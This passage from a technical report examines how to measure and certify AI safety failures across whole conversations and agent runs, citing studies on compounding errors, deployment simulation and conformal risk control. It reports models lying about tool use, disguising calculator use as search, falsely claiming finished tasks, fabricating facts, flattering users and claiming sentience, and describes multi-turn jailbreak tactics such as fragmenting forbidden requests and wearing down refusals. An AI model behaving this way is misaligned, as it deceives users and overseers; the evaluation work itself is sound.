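In Wang and colleagues' analysis, a difference between a model and the experts it learned from counts 50 times as much at the first turn of a 50-turn conversation as at the last. They give the example of a maths tutor that makes a small logical slip. The student objects or gets confused, and the tutor is now in a conversation unlike the expert ones it learned from. They conclude that errors compound quadratically, but their upper bound shows only that errors can't grow faster than that.

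The same kind of bound holds for the gap between real and simulated users. A simulated user might praise a badly flawed edit to a document that a real user would reject, and the two conversations then diverge. A closed-loop test with simulated users therefore measures the failure rate with the simulator, and the difference from the rate with real users can grow with the length of the conversation.

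### Models that change their own data

Machine-learning theorists call the general case performative prediction: acting on a model's predictions changes the data it later receives. For example, a navigation app that forecasts a clear road sends drivers onto it. A model is performatively stable if its predictions fit the outcomes that follow from using them, which may differ from past outcomes. The theory also covers people who adapt deliberately, such as loan applicants who learn what raises a credit score.

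A failure rate measured in closed loop therefore applies only to one version of a model and one population of users. If a developer retrains the model to remove a failure, the new version's conversations will be different. For the new version, the old logs are open-loop data, even though they were closed-loop when the developer collected them.

### Which per-step guarantees carry over to conversations?

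A per-step guarantee extends to the whole conversation if it holds after every possible history, because it then limits the chance of failure at each step, and the independent-step formula gives an upper limit on the chance of failure over the conversation. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a conversation with an attacker. If p is the lowest probability that a safe conversation stays safe for one more turn, over all safe states and all the messages the attacker may send, then the conversation stays safe for k turns with probability at least pᵏ. With p = 95%, the guaranteed probability is 60% for 10 turns and 8% for 50, and a developer who wants 90% can allow only two turns. The attacker in this proof may change only a few characters of a given message, so the guarantee doesn't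 cover someone who argues with the model in their own words.

As the two-state example showed, a guarantee that holds on average over recorded histories doesn't carry over to whole conversations. A guarantee for every history holds in that example but isn't much use, because the worst context has a 5% failure rate, which puts the upper limit on the chance of a failure within 100 steps at 99.4%. Counting the move to the drifted state as a failure lowers the limit to 67%, because the tester then needs a rate that holds only in ordinary contexts, here 1.1% per step. This requires a way to recognise drift when it happens. The 1.1% must also hold in every ordinary context, and sampling alone can't establish that.

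| Per-step rate in the two-state example | Rate | Implied failures in 100 steps | Is it a valid upper limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures, average over recorded contexts | 0.1% | 9.5% | No |
| Failures or drift, any ordinary context | 1.1% | 67% | Yes |
| Failures, any context | 5% | 99.4% | Yes |
| True share of episodes that fail | | 59% | |

Worst cases and averages are easy to confuse. Liu and colleagues offer βᵏ as an improvement on the bound pᵏ. Here p is the lowest probability that a turn leaves the conversation safe, and β is the lowest probability that a turn leaves it safe and also keeps most of its safety margin (its distance from the unsafe states). Both are minimums over all safe states and all permitted attacks. Staying safe with a margin can't be more likely than staying safe, so β can't exceed p, and βᵏ can't be a better bound than pᵏ. But their worked example has β = 0.98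 and p = 0.9. Measured values could show β above p if they rest on different kinds of evidence, and the researchers estimate β by sampling in their experiments.

Averages are valid if they come from the model's own closed-loop runs under the conditions of use. As shown earlier, the sum of the failure rates at each step is then an upper limit, though often a loose one, on the episode failure rate. Another option is to reduce the number of possible histories. The system that solved the million-step Towers of Hanoi puzzle did this by including only the strategy, the position and the last move in each call's prompt.

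Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, faced the same problem with a robot that follows spoken-language instructions such as "place the bowl in the microwave". Their method, KnowNo, uses conformal prediction, which turns a model's confidence scores into a set of options that contains the right one with a chosen probability. If the set has more than one option, the robot asks a person. A guarantee for a single decision doesn't hold for a series of them, because the robot's actions change the situations it faces later. So Ren and colleagues calibrate on whole sequences of decisions, recorded with every earlier action correct. These recordings are representative because the person's help keeps the robot's actions correct until its first failure, and the task counts as failed from that point whatever the robot does next.

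### Harm that no single turn contains

Suppose a tester runs a closed-loop conversation, judges every reply correctly and finds nothing wrong. The conversation may still be harmful. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, call this conversational risk accumulation. Under their definition, a conversation shows it if all of the following hold:

1. The conversation as a whole violates a policy.
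2. A risk score computed from each turn alone stays below a threshold at every turn.
3. Some score that also takes account of the earlier turns reaches its own threshold.

The second condition depends on the quality of the score, because a poor filter that misses a plainly harmful answer would make an ordinary failure look like accumulation. A score that flags every conversation would satisfy the third condition as written, so the condition also needs to require that the score not flag harmless conversations. Mishra and colleagues test for this in their experiments.

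Two of their five types are the clearest examples of harm in the sequence. In fragmentation, a user splits a forbidden request into harmless questions and assembles the answers. In aggregation leakage, the model reveals facts about a person that together identify them. If someone asks separately about a stranger's employer, gym, car and usual train, each answer may be acceptable, but the four together would help a stalker. If 1 conversation in 500 collects all four, the failure rate is 0.2% per conversation and zero per turn, however many turns the tester samples.

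The remaining types are behavioral conditioning (wearing down the model's refusals), intent drift and context poisoning (planting misleading instructions in the chat). All three can change the model's later replies. The last reply may well be harmful on its own, and a good single-turn judge could catch it.

Two theoretical papers prove that such cases must exist. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) shows that two agents may together reach a forbidden capability that neither can reach alone. Its smallest example has three capabilities, one of which requires both of the others. *From Admission to Invariants* (2026) shows that when rules check an agent's actions one at a time, some run will break a limit on the run as a whole, such as a minimum share of safe tools, without breaking any rule. These are existence proofs, so they don't show how often this happens.

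The tester chooses how much the judge sees separately from the sampling unit. In Dhodapkar and Pishori's example, an agent reads a confidential file, writes a summary and emails it to an outsider. No step looks unsafe on its own, but a judge who has read the whole record would mark the email as the failure. If harm is irreversible and visible in the record, there is always a first step at which it appears, so the hazard formula still applies. The tester can then still count steps, provided the judge reads everything up to each one.

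Dhodapkar and Pishori compared judges on 72 runs. A language model that saw one step at a time caught 53% of violations and raised false alarms on 38% of safe runs. When it also saw the three most recent actions, these rates rose to 58% and 47%. Their own monitor, which tracks the agent's risk state, caught 95% with 12% false alarms. The comparison favours the monitor because the monitor classifies actions with the same kind of rules that produced the labels. Those rules check which tools and files the agent used, not what it wrote, so an email with all personal details removed can count as a leak. This may partly explain why all 100 runs on communication tasks counted as violations.

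Some harms have no identifiable first step. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes a user who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic, plausible and within the rules, but over many sessions the assistant may learn which explanations the user accepts, and the user may find it harder to consider other views. The example is only an illustration, and the paper gives no evidence of how often this happens. It warns testers that a sample without an unacceptable reply doesn't show that a system is safe for sustained use. The same is true of a sample of multi-turn conversations if the tester labels only the final answer.

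*Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) looked for signs of psychological risk in 6,237 replies from 705 conversations. The signs tended to recur in neighbouring turns and to appear together in the same reply. The paper treats a single flagged reply as insufficient evidence of psychological harm, but it treats repeated or combined flags as information about the conversation that isolated replies can't provide.

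For harms of this kind, the tester needs a failure rule for the whole conversation, and possibly evidence from outside it, since a transcript doesn't record what the user came to believe. Li and colleagues point out that a change in the user doesn't by itself count as a failure, because good advice also changes people's minds. The rule has to name a specific bad outcome, and the tester has to check whether using the assistant contributed to it.

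## How large is the feedback effect in measured conversations and agent runs?

In theory, errors can grow at most with the square of a conversation's length. Researchers have measured how much a model's earlier outputs affect its later ones in ordinary chats, multi-turn tasks, chains of document edits and long coding sessions. The effect is modest in some settings and large in others.

### Forecasts from recorded conversations

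The strongest evidence that testers can work with single replies comes from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues forecast how often a new model will misbehave. They draw user messages at random from recent ChatGPT traffic, keep everything that came before each message in its conversation, and replace the old model's reply with one from the new model. A language-model grader checks each new reply for 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as disallowed sexual content or a false claim to have finished a task. The forecast for each kind is the share of replies that show it, expressed per 100,000 turns. After the release, the same grader measures the real rate.

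OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) used about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5-series models, held between August 2025 and March 2026. It compared 60 forecasts (20 for each of three releases) with the real rates and found a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so if a behavior really occurs 10 times in 100,000 turns, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15.

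The correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because some kinds of misbehavior are a hundred times as common as others in every model. For GPT-5.4, the rates in the paper give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the assumption that the model would misbehave as often as its predecessor, GPT-5.2. The simulation did not beat that assumption on the preregistered statistical test either. It was more useful for spotting changes. Eleven of the 20 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between the two models, and the simulation came closer than the old rate for eight of those 11.

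| Misbehavior, per 100,000 turns | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The largest forecast error for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, which means using the web browser as a calculator while presenting the action as a search. The forecast was 21 times too low.

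To find the source of the errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 write replies in contexts from GPT-5.2's conversations and in contexts from its own. The difference between the two results measures the effect of inheriting contexts from an older model. The difference between GPT-5.4's test rates in its own contexts and its real rates measures the effect of differences between the test environment and the live service. With a perfect test environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. The larger errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came mostly from the environment. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference in the software that generates replies, which they have since fixed.

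### What the 2.5-fold figure measures

The comparison of the two sets of contexts is the closest thing to a direct measurement of feedback in real chats. GPT-5.4's own contexts contain its earlier replies and the users' reactions to them, while the inherited contexts contain GPT-5.2's. But the comparison measures only the difference in feedback between two similar models, not the size of the effect. GPT-5.2's conversations were also closed loop, with its replies shaping what users wrote next, so if those replies tended to lead conversations into trouble, the recorded contexts include those conversations.

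In the two-state example from the previous section, the failure rate is 0.1% per step in ordinary contexts and 5% in drifted ones. If every run continues for 100 steps whether or not it fails, the average failure rate is 1.9% per step, and about 97% of the failures happen in drifted contexts. If a tester records contexts from an older model that drifts half as often (at 0.5% of steps instead of 1%), the forecast for the new model is 1.1% per step, which is too low by a factor of 1.7. Feedback could therefore cause nearly all the failures while the forecast error stays well inside the 2.5-fold limit.

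Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the method is "a single-turn approximation of the target deployment". In preliminary experiments, they "did not find meaningful improvements to our estimates by simulating multiple turns", though they give no figures. This result is plausible if the recorded contexts already contain about the right share of drift. Simulating more turns also requires a simulated user, which adds its own errors.

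The method therefore suits a new model that resembles its predecessor and serves the same users. It works less well for new abilities, because recorded conversations don't include the requests people will make once they discover them, and the researchers say their results shouldn't be taken as evidence of robustness to a jump in abilities. For the median category, rates varied more within one model's deployment than between successive models, although the researchers note that changes to ChatGPT's instructions may explain some of this.

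OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviors that occur less often than once in 200,000 messages. ChatGPT received 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, so a behavior at that rate would occur 90,000 times a week.

After GPT-5.4's release, the team also searched about 700,000 real replies for new kinds of misaligned behavior and found none. They assumed the search would catch any new kind that appeared at least ten times. A behavior with a rate of 1 in 35,000 replies would appear about 20 times on average, and would have only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. Allowing for up to ten new kinds, the team concludes with 95% confidence that none occurs in more than 1 in 35,000 replies. This guarantee applies per reply, not per conversation or user.

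Models rarely take recorded contexts for tests, which gives these contexts a clear advantage over invented ones. When asked to classify its own runs, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% of runs from each group of traditional tests. A closed-loop test with an artificial user captures feedback, but the model may behave better because it recognises the test.

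### The same method with public data

Outside testers don't have access to ChatGPT's logs. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Sheahan and Carroll sampled about 100,000 conversations, had five OpenAI models rewrite the last reply in each, and compared the resulting rates with those in real traffic. The correlation was 0.65, and 95% of the predictions were within a factor of 11 of the real rate.

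The errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories most closely tied to agent use. About 67% of the sampled conversations had two user turns or fewer, so this test also provides little evidence about long conversations. Even so, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on the old chats at about the same rate as in its real traffic, so old chats can evidently elicit a failure that they predate.

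Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank models from several companies, with another model judging the replies. Across 11 models, their ranking had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for auditing models in artificial multi-turn conversations. Short chats may be enough to tell which model is better behaved, even if they can't be used to estimate the failure rate per long conversation. Sheahan and Carroll also offer a more cautious explanation for the agreement, which is that common, ordinary faults may drive both rankings.

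### Replaying an agent

Simple replay doesn't work for agents. A recorded chat is only text, but an agent episode can depend on hundreds of tool calls that read and change files, query network services and sometimes fail for temporary reasons. If the new model issues a command that the old one didn't, the recording contains no result for it. Running the command on live systems is unsafe because an unreleased model might cause the damage that the test is meant to predict.

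Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate tool responses. They took about 120,000 runs in which OpenAI staff had used GPT-5.4 as a coding agent, and simulated how GPT-5.5 would behave in its place. The tool simulator could consult the original run, execute commands in a copy of the code as it stood at the time, search a database of past tool calls and their results, and read from network services without changing them. To check realism, they showed a judge model the real and simulated endings of a run and asked it to pick the real one. The judge picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids, and 49.5% when it had all of them. A judge that couldn't tell the endings apart would pick the simulated one 50% of the time.

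A simulated run can look real without having realistic failure rates, and the researchers had tuned the simulator against the same judge over eight rounds. The more relevant check is that GPT-5.4, when simulated on its own past runs, misbehaved about as often as it had in the real ones. OpenAI describes the agreement as "just about, within error bars".

The method is less open loop for agents than for chats. The new model rewrites only the last turn, but one turn of a coding agent may contain dozens of steps, each building on the one before. The test therefore includes feedback within that turn, though feedback from earlier turns still comes from the recording. The original run is less useful to the simulator when the new model takes a very different path, which is when feedback matters most.

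### Tasks that arrive in pieces

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) found a large multi-turn effect in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. They took 600 tasks from existing benchmarks, including programming, database queries and school mathematics, and split each into pieces that a simulated user revealed one message at a time. For instance, an arithmetic problem about making snowballs became a vague question followed by four messages with the details. Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, scores were 39% lower on average than when the models received the whole task in one message. Splitting the text did little harm in itself, since models given all the pieces as a list in one message kept 95% of their original score.

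Most of the decline came from lower consistency. The 90th-percentile score on a task, which measures how well the model does on a good run, fell by 16%, while the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles more than doubled. Models tended to answer before they had all the details, fill in the rest with assumptions, and then build on their own wrong answers.

In a smaller experiment with two models, the loss appeared as soon as the task was given in two pieces, and more pieces made little further difference.

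In a variant of the experiment, the simulated user repeated every detail in one final message. GPT-4o scored 76.6 on four of the tasks, up from 59.1 without the reminder. Given the same list in a fresh chat, it scored 90.9. The earlier conversation therefore lowered its score by about 14 points, even though the last message contained everything it needed.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that models fail in these conversations because they misjudge what the user wants, not because they lose any ability. The distinction matters to a developer looking for a fix, but it doesn't change a tester's count of failed conversations.

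### How much of the loss comes from the model's own words?

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested newer models on the same kind of task. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores fell by 0.14 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 0.16 for Grok 4.5 and up to 0.22 for the weakest of the five models. To isolate the effect of the model's own replies, the researchers then replayed each conversation with the user's messages unchanged, replaced every earlier model reply with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again.

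Deleting the model's own words raised the average score by only 0.027, from 0.550 to 0.577, which recovered about a seventh of the 0.19 average loss from splitting the task. The effect varied widely between tasks. Scores rose by 0.22 on tasks that require calls to software tools and fell by 0.13 on programming, where the deleted replies probably contained useful work. Among tasks scored simply as right or wrong, the change turned 51% of the failures into successes and 15% of the successes into failures.

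The researchers also blanked one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 64% of them, at least one such change improved the result. Some of these improvements must be due to chance, because the researchers tested about six replies in each conversation and had picked conversations with poor scores. When they repeated 60 of the strongest interventions, only 72% had the same kind of effect in all three runs.

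These experiments leave out part of the feedback because the user's messages don't change. In the previous section's terms, they compare a half-closed loop with the same loop without the model's contributions.

Real conversations often depend less on the model's earlier replies than tasks deliberately split into pieces do. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, studied real multi-turn chats and found that 36.4% of user turns were self-contained. Replacing all earlier replies with one-sentence summaries often left quality unchanged, and sometimes stopped the model from carrying errors forward. Split tasks are therefore close to a worst case, since every message depends on the ones before it.

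### Documents that pass through many edits

An agent's mistakes can also affect its later work through the files it changes. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, had 19 models edit real documents from 52 fields, such as accounting ledgers, recipes and music notation. Each task paired an edit with its reverse, such as splitting a ledger into files by category and then merging them again. A perfect model would return the original document, so the researchers could score the damage without a reference answer. Each edit ran in a fresh session, and only the document carried over.

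After 20 edits, the three best models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) had lost about 25% of the content on average. The damage keeps accumulating, but more slowly than you would expect from a short test. The table compares GPT-5.4's scores with the scores it would have if each pair of edits lost the same proportion as the first pair.

| Edits | GPT-5.4's score | Score at a constant rate of loss |
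|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94% | 94% |
| 10 | 79% | 75% |
| 20 | 72% | 56% |
| 100 (a separate, longer run) | 59% | 5% |

About 80% of the total loss came from a few large failures, each of which lowered a document's score by at least 10 points in one pair of edits. By the paper's figures, at least one such failure had occurred in 13.9% of GPT-5.4's documents after two edits and in 55.2% after 20. Among documents that had not yet had one, the chance of a large failure fell from about 14% in the first pair of edits to about 5% per pair near the end. A mixture of fragile and sturdy documents would produce this pattern, as with the easy and hard episodes described earlier.

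A two-edit test is also a poor guide to which model to choose. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored 91.5% and 91.1% after two edits, but 48.3% and 64.1% after 20. Irrelevant files in the context lowered GPT-5.4's score by only 0.4 points after two edits, but by 6.3 after 20. All four models tested with a basic set of tools did worse with the tools than without them.

The losses depend heavily on the kind of document, and 17 of the 19 models handled Python code almost without loss. OpenAI's models improved from 14.7% to 71.5% in 16 months, and the newest of them in the study dates from March 2026. These results are about lost content, so they can't be used as a rate of safety failures.

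### Changes in character over long sessions

In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model presents itself differently during long coding sessions. They collected 57 real sessions from volunteers, the longest with 2,484 user turns. At various points in a session they copied the context, asked the model an unrelated question in the copy, such as its favourite programming language, and then discarded the copy so that the question couldn't affect the rest of the session. The model might say in a fresh chat that it has no preferences, but answer "Python" after hours of coding. A judge scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how closely it kept to the standard assistant manner, and the researchers compared these scores with those for answers given after filler text of the same length.

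With one representative session as the context, 17 of 23 models lost at least 0.3 points. The change usually appeared early and didn't grow steadily. A short exchange reminding the model of its role reversed it for nearly all the models tested. When models continued the original task, the long context made their tool calls more accurate, which the researchers attribute to the useful information in it.

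These results don't isolate feedback. All 23 models received the same recorded session, so most were reading another model's words. Shuffled and unrelated sessions shifted the answers by a similar amount. The experiment shows that a long, realistic context changes a model's manner regardless of who wrote it.

*The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracks the internal activations of three models during simulated conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed close to their usual assistant character when coding or writing, but moved away from it in conversations about emotional problems or the nature of AI. The coding result seems to conflict with *ContextEcho*, but 15 turns of simulated coding are very different from a session with thousands of steps, and *ContextEcho* measured answers to an unrelated question rather than internal activations.

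### Conversations with vulnerable users

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from a chatbot. The researchers used a language model to label all 391,562 messages. The chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages, and more than 80% of their messages showed signs of sycophancy (flattery or excessive agreement). Claims of sentience and declarations of romantic interest were much more common in longer conversations. Such messages might keep users talking, or long conversations might make them more likely, and we can't tell which from the logs. We also can't estimate how common such conversations are, because the researchers chose people who had reported harm.

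One person's conversations can account for a large share of a model's failures. GPT-5.4's real rate for replies that reinforce delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs was 5.2 per 100,000 turns, or 520 in 10 million. The people in Moore and colleagues' study had logs of about 20,600 messages each, perhaps half of them from the chatbot. If 5% of the chatbot's messages to one such person reinforced a delusion, that person alone would account for about 520 failures.

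OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". It gave the example of a chatbot that correctly points to a suicide hotline at first but, after many messages, gives an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

In October 2025, OpenAI reported that its latest models "maintained over 95% reliability" in a new set of long conversations chosen because they were likely to cause failures. OpenAI did not specify in its post whether the 95% refers to replies or whole conversations. If it refers to conversations, fewer than 5% of them failed. If it refers to replies, and replies fail independently, then at 95% reliability only about 36% of conversations with 20 replies would have no failure.

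OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported in May that an update had improved safe responses by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 16% in those about harming others. The tests covered cases where the danger becomes clear only gradually. Because a score can't exceed 100%, a 50% improvement means the earlier version responded safely at most two thirds of the time (or at most half, if OpenAI meant percentage points), which is far below 95%. The tests contain different conversations, and OpenAI designed both to be hard, so neither gives a rate for ordinary use. Still, either figure alone would mislead a reader about how well safeguards hold up.

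### Why both sets of results can be right

Most of the apparent disagreement comes from comparing different quantities. Deployment Simulation forecasts the average rate of bad replies in contexts taken from real conversations. If earlier turns make later replies worse, those contexts already include the effect, provided the old model that produced them behaved similarly to the new one. Laban's two studies, and the one by Li, Li and colleagues, instead compare the end of a long interaction with a clean start. That difference can be large even when the forecast of the average rate is accurate.

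The timing of the effects also helps reconcile the results. Splitting a task into two messages already causes most of the loss, and the change of manner in coding sessions usually appears early. A single reply written in a recorded context would capture such an early, lasting shift, but it would miss a slow build-up specific to the new model, such as the corruption of a document over many edits.

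The real rate of emotional reliance, which covers replies that encourage harmful dependency on the chatbot, was three times the forecast. Feedback over many turns seems especially likely in this category. Inherited contexts can account for at most a factor of about 2.5 in any category, and the researchers don't give a cause for this miss. The preliminary finding that more simulated turns don't help is hard to weigh without knowing how many turns they simulated or which kinds of misbehavior they measured.

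Deployment Simulation has been checked only against per-turn rates. OpenAI could also test it on conversations by having a new model continue recorded chats for several turns, then comparing the predicted share of conversations with at least one bad reply to the share after release. If the forecast succeeded for single replies but failed for conversations, that would show how much risk the per-turn rates leave out.

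## How can a whole conversation or agent episode be certified?

The direct way to certify conversations or agent episodes is to draw complete ones at random, mark each as failed or not, and compute a Clopper–Pearson interval for the failure rate. The turns or steps within each one can depend on each other in any way, because the calculation uses only one result from each. The hard parts are choosing the distribution to draw from, running enough complete conversations or episodes, and making sure the tested system is the one people will use.

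### Random conversations from a graph of questions

Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, applied this approach to conversations in which a user seeks dangerous information. Their method, C3LLM, appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. They took 68 harmful goals from a public benchmark, 28 on chemical and biological harm and 40 on cybercrime, and followed four steps for each goal:

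1. They build a graph of 100 questions that language models wrote around the goal's subject. Each question is a node, and a line joins two questions if their meanings are similar but not nearly identical.
2. A random process draws a sequence of questions, for example by moving along the lines from one question to the next. It never repeats a question.
3. The tested model answers the questions in order, with the conversation so far in its context. GPT-4o judges the answers, and the conversation fails if any answer reveals what the goal asks for.
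4. After 50 conversations, they compute a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the chance that a conversation from this random process fails.

In the fixed designs, the random process draws the whole sequence of questions before the conversation starts, so the model's answers don't affect the user's next question. This is the half-closed loop described earlier. In the adaptive design, the next question depends on whether the model answered or refused the last one, which closes the loop, although the simulated user reacts to nothing else in the answer. Both kinds of design give valid intervals because every conversation starts afresh and follows the same rules. But in the adaptive design, each model faces a different mix of conversations, since its refusals affect which questions it gets.

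The table shows the median interval over the 40 cybercrime goals.

| Model | Fixed sequences | Fixed sequences, weighted towards riskier questions | Adaptive sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 47.2%–75.3% | 54.3%–81.3% | 54.3%–81.3% |
| Mistral Large | 40.3%–69.1% | 53.3%–80.5% | 56.5%–83.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.4%–54.8% | 43.2%–71.8% | 39.3%–68.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 22.9%–50.8% | 30.9%–59.7% | 31.8%–60.7% |
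| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.3%–37.1% | 19.5%–46.7% | 19.5%–46.7% |
| Nova Premier | 0.1%–10.6% | 0.1%–10.6% | 0.0%–7.1% |

Adapting to refusals raised the median rate for five of the six models compared with the plain fixed design, but made almost no difference compared with the riskier one. The highest lower bound came from a fourth design, which ignores the graph and sometimes adds a standard jailbreak text. For the median cybercrime goal, DeepSeek-R1 failed in 42 or 43 of 50 such conversations, which gives an interval from 72.1% to 93.5%.

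A test of 50 conversations is much better at showing that a model is unsafe than at showing that it is safe. Amazon's Nova Premier had no failures for the median goal in the adaptive design, but the interval for its failure rate still reaches 7.1%, or 1 in 14. With the same two-sided method, an upper bound below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,700 conversations without a failure. Pooling the goals only partly helps. If a model had no failures in 50 conversations on each of the 40 goals, the upper bound on its average failure rate would be below 0.18%, but a single goal could still have a rate of about 7%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the risk is non-trivial for every model they tested, but Nova Premier's median lower bounds, which lie between 0% and 1.3%, are too low to support that conclusion.

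They also compared the intervals with the share of the 100 questions that drew a harmful answer when asked alone. For DeepSeek-R1 on cybercrime, the interval's lower bound was more than 5 points above that share in 157 of 160 combinations of goal and design. Some of this gap is expected because a conversation fails if any of its answers does. With five independent questions that each have a 20% failure rate, 67% of conversations would fail. The researchers acknowledge that the two numbers aren't directly comparable, and they also found that models gave harmful answers in conversation to questions they refused in isolation.

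These bounds don't apply to real users, because they cover only sequences of questions that other models wrote about 68 harmful goals, drawn according to the researchers' rules. A 70% lower bound doesn't mean that 70% of a chatbot's conversations go wrong, and a 7.1% upper bound doesn't limit the success of a person who invents other questions or tries again. The measured rate also includes the judge's mistakes.

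A tester can replace the distribution and keep the rest of the method. Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) created a programming language for this in *Lumos*. The tester writes a short program describing a distribution over a graph, and the program generates independent draws for a Clopper–Pearson interval. The researchers rewrote C3LLM's graph design in the language and also used it to test a vision model on driving scenes. The language makes the distribution easy to change, but the tester still has to find out how customers talk.

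### Building a conversation bound from single turns

Another approach is to combine bounds on single turns, as in the pᵏ bound described earlier, which shrinks exponentially with the number of turns k. Liu and colleagues prove that no better bound is possible without further assumptions, because if each turn is an independent draw that is safe with probability p, the chance of k safe turns is exactly pᵏ.

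Their extra assumption is that conversations have "modes", which are clusters of similar conversation states. They bound two probabilities from below, one for a turn that stays within its mode and one for a turn that moves to another. Their bound multiplies one factor per turn, chosen according to whether the mode changes. In their example, the worst single turn is safe 90% of the time, so the simple product over 20 turns is 12%. If turns within a mode are safe 98% of the time and mode changes 70% of the time, a conversation with three changes has a bound of

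0.98¹⁷ × 0.7³ = 24%.

With these numbers, the new bound beats the simple product only if the conversation changes mode at most five times. If it changed mode at every turn, the bound would be 0.08%. The user has a lot of control over where a conversation goes, so the gain depends on showing that even an attacker can't make the conversation change mode often.

In experiments, the improved method raised the lower bound on the share of GPT-4o conversations that stay safe from 44% to 55% over 5 turns and from 20% to 32% over 10. The bound for Llama 2 7B rose from 1% to 2% over 20 turns. Under an attack stronger than the small character changes these bounds cover, 78% of GPT-4o's five-turn conversations stayed safe. That is above the 55% bound, which would allow up to 45% of them to fail.

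The word "certified" is also too strong for these numbers. The method requires the lowest safety probability over all states in a mode, but the researchers estimated it from 100 samples per mode. They found the modes by clustering 500 harmless conversations, and they acknowledge that an attacker may lead the model outside those modes. Even if all 100 samples were safe, the 95% lower bound on safety would be about 97% per turn, or 74% over ten turns. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 over ten turns would take about 30,000 samples per mode, all safe, which is as many responses as testing complete conversations would take.

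### Adjusting a system until its average loss is low enough

The methods so far measure a system as it is. Conformal risk control adjusts a setting until the expected loss is below a target α. The setting might be how confident a system must be before it acts without asking a person. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) requires a loss with an upper limit, here 1, that never falls as the setting becomes more permissive. The tester collects n calibration cases and picks the most permissive setting for which

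(1 + total loss on the n cases at that setting)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

If the calibration cases and the next case are exchangeable, the expected loss on the next case is at most α.

To prove this, suppose the tester could see all n + 1 losses, including the next one, and chose the most permissive setting that keeps their average at or below α. The next case is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected loss would be at most α. In practice the tester can't see the next loss and uses the worst value, 1, in its place. The resulting setting is never more permissive than the first, so the expected loss is still at most α.

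With a target α of 1 in 1,000, this method can be satisfied by 999 cases without a loss, whereas the rule of three needs 3,000. It needs fewer cases because it gives a weaker assurance: α limits only the average loss rate over repeated calibrations. A single calibration may produce a setting with a higher true loss rate, and the theorem alone allows that rate to reach 2α in up to half of all calibrations. To meet this report's definition of a guarantee, the tester would still need to add a confidence level.

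### Treating the whole agent run as one case

A tester could apply such a method separately to each step an agent takes. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) warns that this gives no guarantee for the whole run, because the agent's actions change the situations it meets later. Even if each step's guarantee is valid, the limits for the steps add up. Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, notes that a total limit of 10% over three steps leaves 3.3% for each, so the system has to refer many more cases to a person.

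Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, avoid this by making the complete run the case. A run includes the request, every tool call and its result, and the final answer. Each step gets a live risk score between 0 and 1, for example from a check of whether a retrieved document supports the question. An audit later decides whether the step really failed. The step scores S₁, …, S_T combine into a score for the run,

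S = 1 − (1 − S₁)(1 − S₂) … (1 − S_T),

so three steps with scores of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 give 0.43. The system accepts the run if S ≤ λ. Otherwise it abstains, searches again or asks a person. The loss is 1 if the system accepts a run that failed at any step, and 0 otherwise. Calibration picks the largest λ that satisfies the inequality above.

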